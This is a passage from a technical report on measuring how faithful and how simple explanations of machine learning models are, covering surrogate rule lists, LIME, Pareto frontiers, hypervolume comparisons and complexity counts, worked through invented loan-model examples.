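# Fidelity and simplicity in explanations of AI models: trade-off curves and measures of explanation complexity

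## Why an explanation has both a fidelity and a size

An explanation of a machine learning model is a simpler object that stands in for all or part of the model so that a person can follow what the model does. The models themselves are too large to read. ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 50 million learned numbers and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to label one picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). An explanation short enough to read has to leave most of that out. Every explanation therefore has both a fidelity, which is how closely it matches the model, and a complexity, which is how large it is. Higher fidelity usually requires a larger explanation.

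Researchers don't use consistent terms for these properties. Gilpin and colleagues use "completeness" for roughly what others call fidelity or faithfulness. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected the formulas in use and found that researchers gave the same quantity different names and also used a single term for different quantities.

### A loan model in three rules

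Take an invented case. A bank has a neural network that reads forty facts about an applicant and returns either "approve" or "refuse". Nobody at the bank can follow its arithmetic. An analyst runs 1,000 past applications through the network, records the answers, and writes a short list of rules that reproduces as many of them as possible:

1. If debt repayments take more than 45% of income, refuse.
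2. Otherwise, if the applicant missed a payment in the last year, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Such a list is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. Suppose the network approves 600 of the applications and refuses 400, and the list agrees with the network on 900 of the 1,000. The list's fidelity is then 0.90, and its complexity, measured by the number of rules, is 3.

This list covers every applicant, but an explanation can cover far fewer. If the bank only wants to tell one woman why the network refused her, it needs an explanation that holds for her and for applicants much like her. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) shows that this is easier because a straight line that fits a winding boundary badly as a whole can fit a short stretch of it well. A fidelity figure therefore applies only to a stated set of inputs, and 0.90 on last year's applicants doesn't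 guarantee 0.90 on next year's.

For yes-or-no answers, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the explanation and the model match, the formula in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023). When the model returns a number, researchers often use R², which compares the explanation's errors with how much the model's outputs vary in the first place:

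R² = 1 − (mean squared gap between model and explanation) ÷ (variance of the model's outputs)

Suppose the network gives four applicants scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the explanation gives them 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. Every gap is 0.1, so the mean squared gap is 0.01. The variance of the network's scores is 0.05, so R² is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8. A perfect match would give an R² of 1. Some papers reverse the scale. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as the average error, so that lower is better, and calls this a little paradoxical. In this report, higher fidelity always means a closer match.

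Complexity is harder to measure, because people care about effort. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental work a user must do to understand the explanation, and observe that the formulas in use all measure some kind of size. For a rule list, one can count the rules or the conditions inside them. For a feature attribution, which lists how much each input contributed to one answer, *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) counts the nonzero contributions. Experiments with people are needed to test whether such counts track effort.

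### The two useless extremes

Perfect fidelity is easy to get. Gilpin and colleagues point out that publishing all of a network's operations and parameters describes it with complete accuracy. If the analyst gives the loan officers a copy of the network, the copy's fidelity is 1.00, but they know no more than before. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation that matched the model completely would equal the model, so nobody would need the original.

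A model that is already small enough to read is an exception, because a copy of it is a good explanation. For this reason, Rudin argues that people should build such models from the start for high-stakes decisions. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. It draws on more than 130 factors, yet a three-rule list using age, sex and past offences predicted about equally well on data from Broward County, Florida. The conflict between fidelity and simplicity goes away where such a simple model exists, but remains for networks that nobody knows how to replace with one.

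At the other extreme, the one-line list "approve everyone" is as small as a list can be. It matches the bank's network 60% of the time because the network approves 60% of applicants. A constant answer can match this often because there are only two possible answers. If the network returned an interest rate to two decimal places, a single constant rate would be wrong for almost every applicant. The score also depends on how often the network gives each answer. If it had refused 95% of applicants, "refuse everyone" would have scored 0.95, higher than the analyst's 0.90.

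A raw match rate is therefore hard to interpret without the constant's score beside it. One remedy is to report how much of the gap between the constant and a perfect match the explanation closes. The three rules close 0.30 of the 0.40 gap, or 75%. R² already includes this correction, since a constant set at the model's average output scores exactly 0. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) turns each explanation into a predictor and scores it on unseen data, with a constant prediction as the floor. It also scores scrambled versions of each explanation to check that the score depends on the explanation's content.

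Every useful explanation lies somewhere between a full copy of the model, which has perfect fidelity, and a constant output, which has minimal size. Gilpin and colleagues conclude that one should judge a method by its whole curve between these two extremes. The best points on such a curve form a Pareto frontier, where fidelity cannot improve unless the explanation gets larger.

### Predictions, activations, circuits

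The loan rules explain a model's predictions, meaning the outputs it returns for given inputs. An analyst only needs to run the model to build and test this kind of explanation.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally on the way to an answer. Gilpin and colleagues describe ResNet's activations as passing through about 100 layers, each with 64 to 2,048 channels per pixel. Researchers study activations by layer, by single unit, or by direction (a weighted combination of units). An explanation of activations rewrites them using a few parts that a person can name, as a sparse autoencoder tries to do. The explanation's fidelity is how close the rewritten numbers are to the originals.

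A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. In the bank's network, it might be the few units that combine income and debt into something like a ratio. Researchers can test the claim by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking whether the network's answers stay the same. They can measure the circuit's size by counting its components and connections.

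### Bits and surprise

Several measures of size and error are in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads.

Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish eight cases, so three bits are more than enough to identify one roll of a fair six-sided die. Identifying three rolls together is more efficient. They have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible outcomes, and eight answers can distinguish 256, so each roll takes 8/3, or about 2.67, bits. Longer batches bring the average down towards log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits, but never below it.

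Surprise applies the same idea to a single event. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the event's probability. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, a four on a fair die has 2.58 bits, and a certain event has 0. The surprises of independent events add, so heads together with a four, which has probability 1/12, has a surprise of 1 + 2.58 = 3.58 bits.

Surprise is useful for judging explanations because it depends on what the observer expected. To someone who knows nothing about the bank, each answer from the network is like a coin toss and carries 1 bit of surprise. Someone who has the three-rule list can assign a probability of 0.9 to whatever answer the list gives. The surprise is then only 0.15 bits when the network returns that answer and 3.32 bits when it returns the other one. Over many applications, the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits each, so the list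 roughly halves the surprise. Writing the list down also takes some number of bits, called its description length, so in principle size and error can be measured in the same unit.

### What one number leaves out

Suppose a second analyst produces a list of thirty rules that also matches the network on 900 of the 1,000 applications. The two lists have the same fidelity, but a loan officer could memorise the shorter one and would have to look things up in the other. Rudin gives a more extreme example for rule-based models in general. Methods that add one condition at a time, without searching for the best set as a whole, might use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy.

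Size alone is also an unreliable score. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by known amounts and checked which quality metrics got worse. The damaged explanations scored better than the intact ones on complexity and sparseness, two established metrics of how concentrated an explanation is on a few features.

Fidelity and size can be combined into a single score, but the ranking of explanations then depends on how much weight size gets. Rudin's formula for finding good rule lists adds the share of training cases a model gets wrong to a constant λ times its number of rules. LIME, a widely used method that fits a small model around a single prediction, minimises a similar sum. The same formula can score fidelity if mismatches with the bank's network count as the errors. Setting λ to 0.01 then treats one extra rule as equal to one percentage point of lost fidelity. The three-rule list scores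 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13, and a list of eight rules that mismatches on only 5% of applications scores 0.05 + 0.08, which is also 0.13. Lower scores are better, so the longer list scores better when λ is 0.005 (0.09 to 0.115), and the shorter one does when λ is 0.02 (0.16 to 0.21). A reader who sees only the totals can't work out how the lists would rank under a different λ.

### Fidelity, accuracy and persuasion

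Fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches the model, while accuracy measures how closely a model's predictions match what happened, which here is whether each applicant repaid the bank. Suppose the network is right about repayment for 80% of applicants. The three rules have a fidelity of 0.90, so they disagree with the network on 10% of applicants. The rules' accuracy is 70% if the network was right about all of those applicants, and 90% if it was wrong about all of them.

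Eshbaugh (2025) measured a gap of this kind in *Faithful to What?* He trained a small network to predict people's medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's outputs. The formula matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the real costs, it scored 0.67, lower than both the network (0.87) and a linear formula fitted directly to the real costs (0.78). He reports no spread over repeated trainings for these figures, so the exact size of the gap may not be reliable. On Californian house prices, a linear surrogate matched the network about equally well (R² around 0.65) in the middle range of incomes and in the richest tenth, but its errors on real prices were larger than the network's in the middle range and smaller in the richest tenth.

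None of this makes the surrogates worse explanations. If the bank's network wrongly refuses everyone from one town, a faithful explanation has to reproduce that mistake so that people can find it. For this reason, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that tests of faithfulness should not use human-supplied correct answers.

A more awkward limit is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs without matching its reasons. In Rudin's example, again about criminal risk, a model may use age and criminal history but never race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a surrogate that uses race can reproduce the model's answers fairly well, but it would be false as an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg trace fidelity scores to the assumption that two models give the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and Rudin's example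 violates this assumption. This is a good reason to look at activations and circuits as well as predictions when trying to find a model's reasons.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) uses "plausibility" to mean how convincing people find an explanation. An explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight misrepresents how the model works.

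Subhash and colleagues leave convincingness off their list of properties for a related reason. A faithful explanation is still a success if it makes the model look absurd. Gilpin and colleagues also repeat a warning that human judges are strongly biased towards simpler descriptions. A team that tunes its explanations to people's ratings is therefore likely to end up with short ones, and may never find out how much fidelity it lost.

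## Reading a fidelity–simplicity curve

Plotting the fidelity of several explanations against their size shows how much fidelity the shorter ones lose. Suppose the bank has a second network, for business loans, which approves half of its applicants. An analyst fits four rule lists to the network's answers on 1,000 past applications. Each list's error is 1 minus its fidelity, and the number of rules is again a proxy for complexity.

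| Surrogate | Rules | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.30 |
| B | 6 | 0.22 |
| C | 10 | 0.05 |
| D | 8 | 0.24 |

### Dominance and the frontier

One explanation dominates another when it is at least as good on both fidelity and simplicity and better on one. B dominates D because it has two fewer rules and a lower error, so someone who cares only about size and fidelity has no reason to use D. This is the only case of dominance in the table. C has a lower error than D but two more rules, and A is the smallest list but has the largest error. The Pareto frontier therefore consists of A, B and C.

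The example leaves out the useless one-line list "approve everyone", which has an error of 0.50 but would also be on the frontier because no list is shorter.

The frontier is shaped like a staircase. With two to five rules, the lowest available error is 0.30. It drops to 0.22 at six rules and to 0.05 at ten. A plot that joins the points with straight lines wrongly suggests that a four-rule list with an error of 0.26 is available.

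### Choosing a point with a penalty or a limit

Rudin's formula is a weighted sum, the error plus λ times the number of rules. At λ = 0.03125, A scores 0.30 + 0.0625 and C scores 0.05 + 0.3125, so both come to 0.3625. B scores 0.22 + 0.1875 = 0.4075, which is worse. B beats A only if λ is below 0.02 and beats C only if λ is above 0.0425, so no λ makes B the best of the three. The weighted sum picks C for every λ below 0.03125 and A for every λ above it, even though B is on the frontier.

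No value of λ selects B because B lies above the straight line from A to C. That line passes through an error of 0.175 at six rules, although no actual list exists at that point. If B's error had been 0.17, some values of λ would have selected it. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls points like B "unsupported" and notes that weighted sums can miss them when the options are discrete or the frontier isn't convex (a convex frontier bows towards the ideal corner of low size and low error). *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) gives the general condition. A weighted sum can reach a frontier point only if one can draw a straight line through it (a flat surface, when there are more than two objectives) with every other option on or beyond that line. Such a line always exists for convex problems, but it may not exist for rule lists because they have whole numbers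 of rules.

The analyst can instead set a maximum size and choose the list with the lowest error within it, or set a minimum fidelity and choose the smallest list that meets it. Either method can select B.

| Way of choosing | Setting | Selected list |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | λ below 0.03125 | C |
| Weighted sum | λ above 0.03125 | A |
| Size limit | 2 to 5 rules | A |
| Size limit | 6 to 9 rules | B |
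| Size limit | 10 rules or more | C |
| Fidelity floor | up to 0.70 | A |
| Fidelity floor | above 0.70, up to 0.78 | B |
| Fidelity floor | above 0.78, up to 0.95 | C |

According to *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026), optimising one quantity under a limit on the other reaches the non-convex parts of a frontier but takes more computing. A limit can also be impossible to meet, as *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) notes for the design of mechanical structures. Here, no list meets a limit of one rule or a fidelity floor of 0.97. If two lists within the limit have the same error, the analyst should choose the shorter one, because the longer one is dominated.

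Limits are not necessarily better. Going from A to B adds four rules and reduces error by 0.08, or 0.02 per rule. Going from B to C adds another four and reduces error by 0.17, or 0.0425 per rule. Anyone who thinks the first reduction justifies four more rules, and who weighs every rule equally, should also accept the second step. B only makes sense for a reader with a firm limit, such as a loan officer whose form has room for six rules. Such limits exist. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who may not have time for a complex description, with a scientist who would spend much longer on an explanation that helps with a discovery.

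The limit also hides gains just beyond it. An analyst who allows nine rules gets B and never learns that a tenth rule would cut the error from 0.22 to 0.05. Using the weighted sum or looking at all three frontier points would reveal this.

### LIME's objective

LIME is an early case of a method that writes the trade-off into its definition. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how their method explains a text classifier's answer. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a small linear model, with one coefficient per word, to the classifier's outputs. The explanation of input x is

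ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

f is the classifier, and G is the class of allowed explanations, such as linear models or decision trees. The loss L is the squared gap between f and the candidate g, summed over the copies with closeness weights π_x. Ω measures the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero coefficients. "argmin" means the candidate with the smallest total.

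In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for explanations of up to K words and to infinity for longer ones. This makes the objective a size limit, although it looks like a weighted sum with the weight included in Ω. For the bank's four lists, the objective selects B with K = 6, but C with Ω equal to 0.03 times the number of rules.

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, restate LIME's idea with two thresholds. They fit logic programs to neural networks that have learned which recipes people prefer. A candidate counts as an approximation if its error is within a tolerance ε of the best error in its class, and as an explanation if its complexity is also at most κ. Suppose κ is 7 rules in the bank example. The best error is C's 0.05, so with ε = 0.20 the cutoff is 0.25 and B qualifies. With ε = 0.10 only C is accurate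 enough, and it is too long, so no explanation exists. This definition has a weakness, because ε is relative to the best candidate available. If the best possible list had an error of 0.45, it would pass the error test even with ε = 0. A fidelity floor avoids this problem because it requires a minimum agreement with the network, however well the other candidates do.

Ribeiro and colleagues kept K constant and left other values to future work, so they evaluated a single size. Gilpin and colleagues argue for judging methods by the whole curve, partly on ethical grounds. They think it is wrong to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limitations those people can't understand, so a method should also offer more detailed descriptions to anyone willing to read them. They consider surrogates well suited to comparing methods, because one can measure a surrogate's faithfulness by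 running it and its size by counting its parts. DeepRED, at one end of the range, converts deep networks into decision trees that follow the networks closely but can be quite large.

### Comparing whole curves

Suppose a rival method produces list E, with 2 rules and an error of 0.20, and list F, with 6 rules and an error of 0.15, for the same network. The rival has the lower error at every size from two to nine rules. From ten rules upwards, C has a lower error than either of the rival's lists. The curves cross, so the better method depends on how long a list the reader can use.

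Researchers who want one number per curve often use the hypervolume. With two axes, this is the area of the region that the curve's points dominate, cut off at a reference point worse than all of them. Put the reference at 12 rules and an error of 0.5. The first method's region then has three strips:

- from 2 to 6 rules, 4 × (0.5 − 0.30) = 0.80
- from 6 to 10 rules, 4 × (0.5 − 0.22) = 1.12
- from 10 to 12 rules, 2 × (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.90

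The total is 2.82. D adds nothing, because its region lies inside B's. B adds 0.32, although no weighted sum would ever select it.

An error of 0.5 is a sensible place for the reference, since a constant answer has that error and so contributes no area. No such natural boundary exists for the number of rules. If the analyst moves the reference to 20 rules, the last strip becomes ten rules wide and the total rises to 6.42. The change also reverses the comparison with the rival:

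| Reference point | A, B and C | E and F |
|---|---|---|
| 12 rules, error 0.5 | 2.82 | 3.30 |
| 20 rules, error 0.5 | 6.42 | 6.10 |

The two methods tie when the reference point is at 16.8 rules. Their ranking can reverse like this only when the curves cross, because a curve whose points dominate another's always has the larger hypervolume. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) lists this property among the advantages of hypervolume.

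*Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) sets the reference at the worst value that any compared method produced, plus a margin of 0.05. This rule is sensible, but it makes the scores depend on which methods are compared. In the bank's case, adding a third method with a single 20-rule list would move the size reference past 20 and put the first method ahead of its rival, though neither had changed. The same paper divides each area by the largest possible one, which helps when comparing datasets but can't undo the reversal, because both methods' areas get the same divisor. *APEX* (2026), which follows models during training, also warns that the reference affects how to interpret hypervolume. For comparisons over time, it uses scores from early in training so that large initial gains don't inflate the result.

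Hypervolume is still useful when methods have penalties on different scales. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) compared ways of training small, readable networks. The same penalty weight had a different effect in each, so the paper compared areas over prediction error, number of connections and depth.

### Pareto probing

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, applied hypervolume to probes, which are classifiers trained on a language model's frozen activations to find out whether those activations contain some property, such as each word's part of speech. Accuracy on the linguistic task takes the place of fidelity. A powerful probe may learn the task by itself, so its accuracy shows little about the model. Very simple probes are also misleading. With the simplest probes, Pimentel and colleagues found that a "one-hot" code, which identifies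 only the word, gave better results than the activations of the language model BERT. They concluded that researchers should compare whole frontiers.

For each combination of language, task and representation, Pimentel and colleagues trained 100 linear probes. They penalised the nuclear norm of 50 probes (the sum of the singular values of the probe's weight matrix, a measure of the matrix's size) and capped the rank of the other 50, which is the number of independent directions the probe can use. A penalty can safely trace the frontier for the nuclear norm because the training problem is convex when the activations are fixed. The nuclear norm has no maximum, and the hypervolume is undefined without one, so they cut the norm off at 400 for the labelling tasks and at 700 for sentence parsing.

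In Pimentel and colleagues' English part-of-speech results, the curves for one-hot codes and ALBERT, a relative of BERT, cross. One-hot codes were best with simple probes, and ALBERT was best with complex ones. The hypervolumes were 0.85 for one-hot codes and 0.93 for ALBERT, so a reader who saw only those numbers would miss the advantage of one-hot codes with simple probes. For this reason, they advise against publishing hypervolumes without the curves.

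Hypervolumes can also help check a claim about dominance. Pimentel and colleagues write that one-hot codes and fastText (a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context) dominate BERT on part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In Finnish, the hypervolumes under the nuclear norm are 0.90 for fastText, 0.86 for BERT and 0.84 for one-hot codes. One-hot codes have a smaller hypervolume than BERT, so they can't dominate it on their own. The claim can only hold for one-hot codes and fastText together, with one-hot codes covering the simple end.

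The ranking also changes with the measure of complexity. With rank on the axis, BERT led fastText in Finnish by 0.80 to 0.78. When Pimentel and colleagues instead measured a probe's complexity by how well it could memorise shuffled labels, the two tied at 0.71. These hypervolumes have no error bars, so gaps of 0.02 may be noise. On a harder task, parsing whole English sentences, BERT scored 0.57 and fastText 0.40. Part-of-speech labelling may be too easy to separate the methods, since looking up each word's most common label gets 86% right in English.

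### Quantities that aren't on the axes

A hypervolume reflects only the quantities on the axes. *P²CE* (2026) compares methods that find counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to a person's data that would flip the model's decision. Its axes are the number of changes and two measures of their size. MAPOCAM, an older method, had the highest hypervolume on every dataset, and P²CE's was close to it. But MAPOCAM took 100 seconds on one dataset where P²CE took less than one, and it more often proposed changes that would make the person an outlier.

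A fidelity–simplicity curve can also leave out the accuracy of the model itself. In *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023), a simple classifier performs the final step of a neural network. One version finds the training examples most similar to the input and takes a majority vote. Showing the user all of those examples explains the prediction completely. Showing fewer is simpler but less faithful, and the examples shown can contradict the prediction. For instance, if five of nine similar examples are toxic and four are not, the three closest may all be non-toxic. If the designer instead bases the vote on only three examples and shows all three, the explanation is short and complete, but the predictions may get worse, which a plot of fidelity against size wouldn't show.

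### The frontier covers only what somebody searched

*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) defines dominance relative to a stated class of explanations. A claim that an explanation is Pareto-optimal is incomplete unless it states that class. Suppose the analyst's first program found A, B, C and D, and a better program later found E and F. E dominates A and F dominates B, so two of the three original points drop off the frontier, although the network has not changed. Rudin's example of needlessly long rule-based models suggests that the gap between the explanations a program finds and the best ones available can be large.

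LIME's class of explanations is too narrow for some models. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro". LIME explains images by the presence or absence of patches, and no set of patches, however large, can express a tint that covers the whole picture. LIME's search within its class is also approximate. Finding the best K words exactly is intractable, so LIME chooses K words with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients. Another set of K words might match the classifier better, so a plotted LIME curve is a lower bound on the fidelity that K words could achieve.

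MAPOCAM takes a long time to run, but it guarantees that its counterfactuals are Pareto-optimal. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations* gives a weaker guarantee, that no explanation within a set distance on both measures dominates the one returned. Whether an explanation passes depends on the distance chosen. The bank's list D would pass with a distance of one rule and 0.01 of error, because B, which dominates it, is two rules and 0.02 away, but D would fail with a distance of three rules and 0.05.

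### Curves scored on the data used for fitting

A search that misses good explanations makes a curve look too low. Scoring surrogates on the same cases used to fit them makes the curve look too high, usually more so for larger surrogates, because they can fit more of the sample's accidental patterns. A list with one rule for each of the 1,000 applications would have zero error on those applications but would be useless for the next applicant. C's error of 0.05 may be low for the same reason. If B had an error of 0.24 on new applications and C had 0.25, B would dominate C, and C would drop off the frontier.

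In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, White (2026) uses his method, FLEX, to explain classifiers that can give several labels to one item, such as the moods of a piece of music. FLEX fits a linear formula to the classifier's answers and lists features with positive or negative weights for each label. White plots fidelity against k, the number of features per label, on five datasets, and compares FLEX with decision trees and Lasso. He measures fidelity by AUC, the chance that the surrogate scores a random item that the classifier gave the label above a random item that it didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

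The FLEX curve rises throughout, ending at 0.969 on Emotions, the music dataset, and at 0.995 on Enron, a set of emails. The trees get worse as they grow, falling on Emotions from 0.858 with about 3 features to 0.764 with about 20. White concludes that "any choice of k yields reliable fidelity" for FLEX, while the trees need careful tuning.

However, the curves aren't comparable. White fitted the trees and Lasso on one half of the data and scored them on the other, but he fitted and scored FLEX on the same half, as he notes beside the plot. Overfitting usually shows up as lower fidelity on unseen data, so scoring FLEX on the data it was fitted to would hide it. The risk of overfitting is considerable on Enron, which has 1,001 features and an average of only 64 positive examples per label.

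How much in-sample scoring inflates the FLEX curve is unknown. It doesn't guarantee a high score. White also tested a variant that estimates the spread of the features separately for each label, and it reached only 0.814 on Enron, against 0.994 for FLEX. Both were scored on the data they were fitted to, so the comparison supports his choice of a shared estimate, but it doesn't show how either version would do on new emails. White already splits every dataset in half, so he could fit FLEX on the first half and score it on the second, but he reports no such curve.

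The decline in the trees' scores is also less damaging than it looks. The 3-feature tree on Emotions dominates the 20-feature one, so the larger tree isn't on the frontier. If White had plotted the best tree with at most k features, the curve would have stayed at 0.858 or higher. The analyst would still have to choose the depth, and choosing it by the score on the test half would slightly fit the tree to that half. Keeping a third set of items only for choosing the depth avoids this.

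## Counting parts, and whether people find fewer parts easier

One rule list can have fewer rules than another but more conditions in total. Whether a list is on the frontier can therefore depend on which count measures size.

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics for explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Parsimony, meaning low complexity, is one of the seven qualities in their scheme. They regard human experiments as the gold standard for testing whether an explanation helps people, but automatic metrics are cheaper and quicker.

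### Rules, conditions and overlap

In a rule list like the bank's, each rule applies only when no earlier rule has applied. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, work instead with decision sets, whose rules a reader can take in any order. The "if" part of each rule is one or more tests joined by AND. They define four quantities:

- The size of a set is its number of rules.
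- The length of a rule is its number of tests.
- The cover of a rule is the group of cases in the data that pass all its tests.
- The overlap of two rules is the group of cases that both rules cover.

Overlap matters because two rules may give the same applicant different answers. The rule set then needs a way to choose between them, which the reader also has to understand. An applicant that no rule covers gets a default answer.

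Take an invented set of three rules for the bank's 1,000 applications:

1. If repayments exceed 45% of income, refuse. (Covers 300 applications.)
2. If the applicant missed a payment and has no savings, refuse. (Covers 200.)
3. If income exceeds 60,000 and there are no missed payments, approve. (Covers 400.)

Fifty applicants satisfy rules 1 and 2, forty satisfy rules 1 and 3, and nobody can satisfy both rules 2 and 3. The set has a size of 3 and an average rule length of 5/3, or about 1.67 tests. Together the rules cover 810 applicants, so 190 get the default answer. Lakkaraju and colleagues score overlap by averaging over all pairs of rules, which gives (50 + 40 + 0)/3 = 30 applicants, or 0.03 of the total. The share of applicants who satisfy two rules is 0.09, three times that score. The gap widens as sets grow. Their 12-rule set for diagnosing patients scores 0.09, but 12 rules form 66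 pairs, so the average patient must have satisfied several pairs.

A rule list never has overlap, because each case stops at the first rule that fits. But to know that the third rule applies, a reader must check that the first two don't. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore define the length of a rule in a list as the number of tests in it and in all the rules before it, and they leave out the closing "otherwise". By this convention, the analyst's original three-rule loan list has two rules, with lengths 1 and 2.

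They compared four rule-learning methods on the records of about 150,000 patients, each with one of six diseases. The rules were the model itself, so the last column of the table shows accuracy rather than fidelity, measured as the AUC averaged over the diseases (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Method | Rules | Average length | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their decision set | 12 | 3.17 | 0.612 |
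| Bayesian decision list | 11 | 8.46 | 0.592 |
| CBA (a rule list) | 32 | 8.60 | 0.630 |
| CN2 (a decision set) | 38 | 9.78 | 0.648 |

All four methods are on the frontier when size is measured by the number of rules, but the Bayesian list drops off when size is measured by average rule length, because the paper's decision set dominates it.

The Bayesian list's average rule length is high because the convention for lists adds the tests in all earlier rules to each rule's length. If its 11 rules were about equally long, an average of 8.46 means about 1.4 tests per rule as printed, or 16 in the whole list. The decision set has 12 × 3.17, or about 38, so the list was probably shorter as printed. The figure for CBA can't follow the stated convention, because even a list of 32 one-test rules would average 16.5. Anyone who reuses these lengths should recompute them from the rules.

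Reducing one count can also raise another. Lakkaraju and colleagues learn a decision set by maximising a weighted sum of seven terms, which cover size, length, overlap and accuracy among other things. When they removed the two terms for size and length, the average rule grew from 3.17 to 6.88 tests, the AUC rose from 0.612 to 0.636, and overlap fell from 0.09 to 0.04. Longer rules cover fewer cases, so they overlap less, and an analyst who shortens the rules should expect more ties between rules to break.

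Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) use the same format as a surrogate for a black-box model. They fit a small number of compact decision sets, each describing the model's behaviour in one region of the data.

### Trees, and the length of one answer

Each path from the top of a decision tree to a leaf, or endpoint, is a rule whose conditions are joined by AND. The tree therefore has as many rules as leaves, and its depth is the number of conditions in its longest rule. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) notes that these rules never overlap and together cover every case.

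Two trees with eight leaves can differ a lot in depth. A balanced one has depth 3, and every case goes through three tests. A lopsided one, in which each test sends one group straight to an answer and the rest on to the next test, has depth 7. The balanced tree is much simpler by depth, but if half of the remaining cases get an answer at each test in the lopsided tree, the average case there goes through just under two tests. A loan officer who handles one applicant at a time would then get through the lopsided tree faster, while an auditor who has to check every rule would probably prefer the balanced one.

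*Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT* measures complexity from the officer's point of view, as the amount of information a model needs to explain a given prediction. The average depends on the cases as well as the model. If next year's applicants mostly reach the bottom of the lopsided tree, its average will rise even though the tree hasn't changed.

### How many features are enough

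For a linear model, the usual count is the number of nonzero weights, which LIME limits to K. For attributions, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose a refinement called effective complexity. They rank the features by the size of their attributions, hold the top k at their actual values, and let the others vary. The effective complexity is the smallest k for which the model's expected error stays below a tolerance ε. This count leaves out features whose effect is real but tiny, but it depends on ε.

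Another way to explain a single answer is to list features of the input that were enough to produce it. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call a set of features a sufficient reason if keeping their values fixed guarantees the same answer, whatever values the other features take. The explanation's complexity is the number of features in the set.

A model might approve anyone who owns a home, and anyone who has both a steady job and savings. For a woman with all three, {home} is a sufficient reason for approval, and so is {job, savings}. Removing any feature from either set makes it insufficient, so both are "subset-minimal", but {home} is the smallest. A method that guarantees only subset-minimality may report two features where one is enough.

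Strict sufficiency often requires a long list of features, so researchers relax it. Bassan and colleagues require only that the answer stay the same with probability at least δ when the other features vary at random. This probability is a kind of fidelity for one answer, and *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) uses its established name, "same-decision probability". Suppose each of the three facts is true for half of all applicants, independently. The probability of approval is then 0.75 if the explanation mentions only the steady job and 0.625 if it mentions nothing. So {job} passes at δ = 0.7, but at δ = 0.6 the empty set also passes, and it is useless in the same way as "approve everyone".

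Adding a true fact can even make such an explanation worse. A man who owns a home and has savings but no steady job also gets approved. The probability of approval is 0.625 when the explanation mentions nothing, but falls to 0.5 when it mentions "no steady job". Bassan and colleagues trace much of the difficulty of finding small sufficient reasons to this behaviour. Even for a decision tree, finding a subset-minimal probabilistic reason for one answer is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The size a quick search finds is therefore only an upper bound on the smallest size. Bassan and colleagues prove that the search is much easier when a single set of features has to work on average across a whole dataset.

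Wang and colleagues set a limit of k features and look for the set that maximises the model's average output score. They prefer this to the same-decision probability because that measure ignores how far a score is from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same decision. They find that accepting a slightly weaker guarantee can give simpler explanations.

### Entropy, and three measures that disagree

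A plain count treats an attribution of 0.01 and one of 0.97 alike. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure instead how evenly the credit is spread. They convert the attributions a₁, …, a_d into shares,

p_i = |a_i| ÷ (|a₁| + … + |a_d|)

and define complexity as the entropy of the shares:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d)

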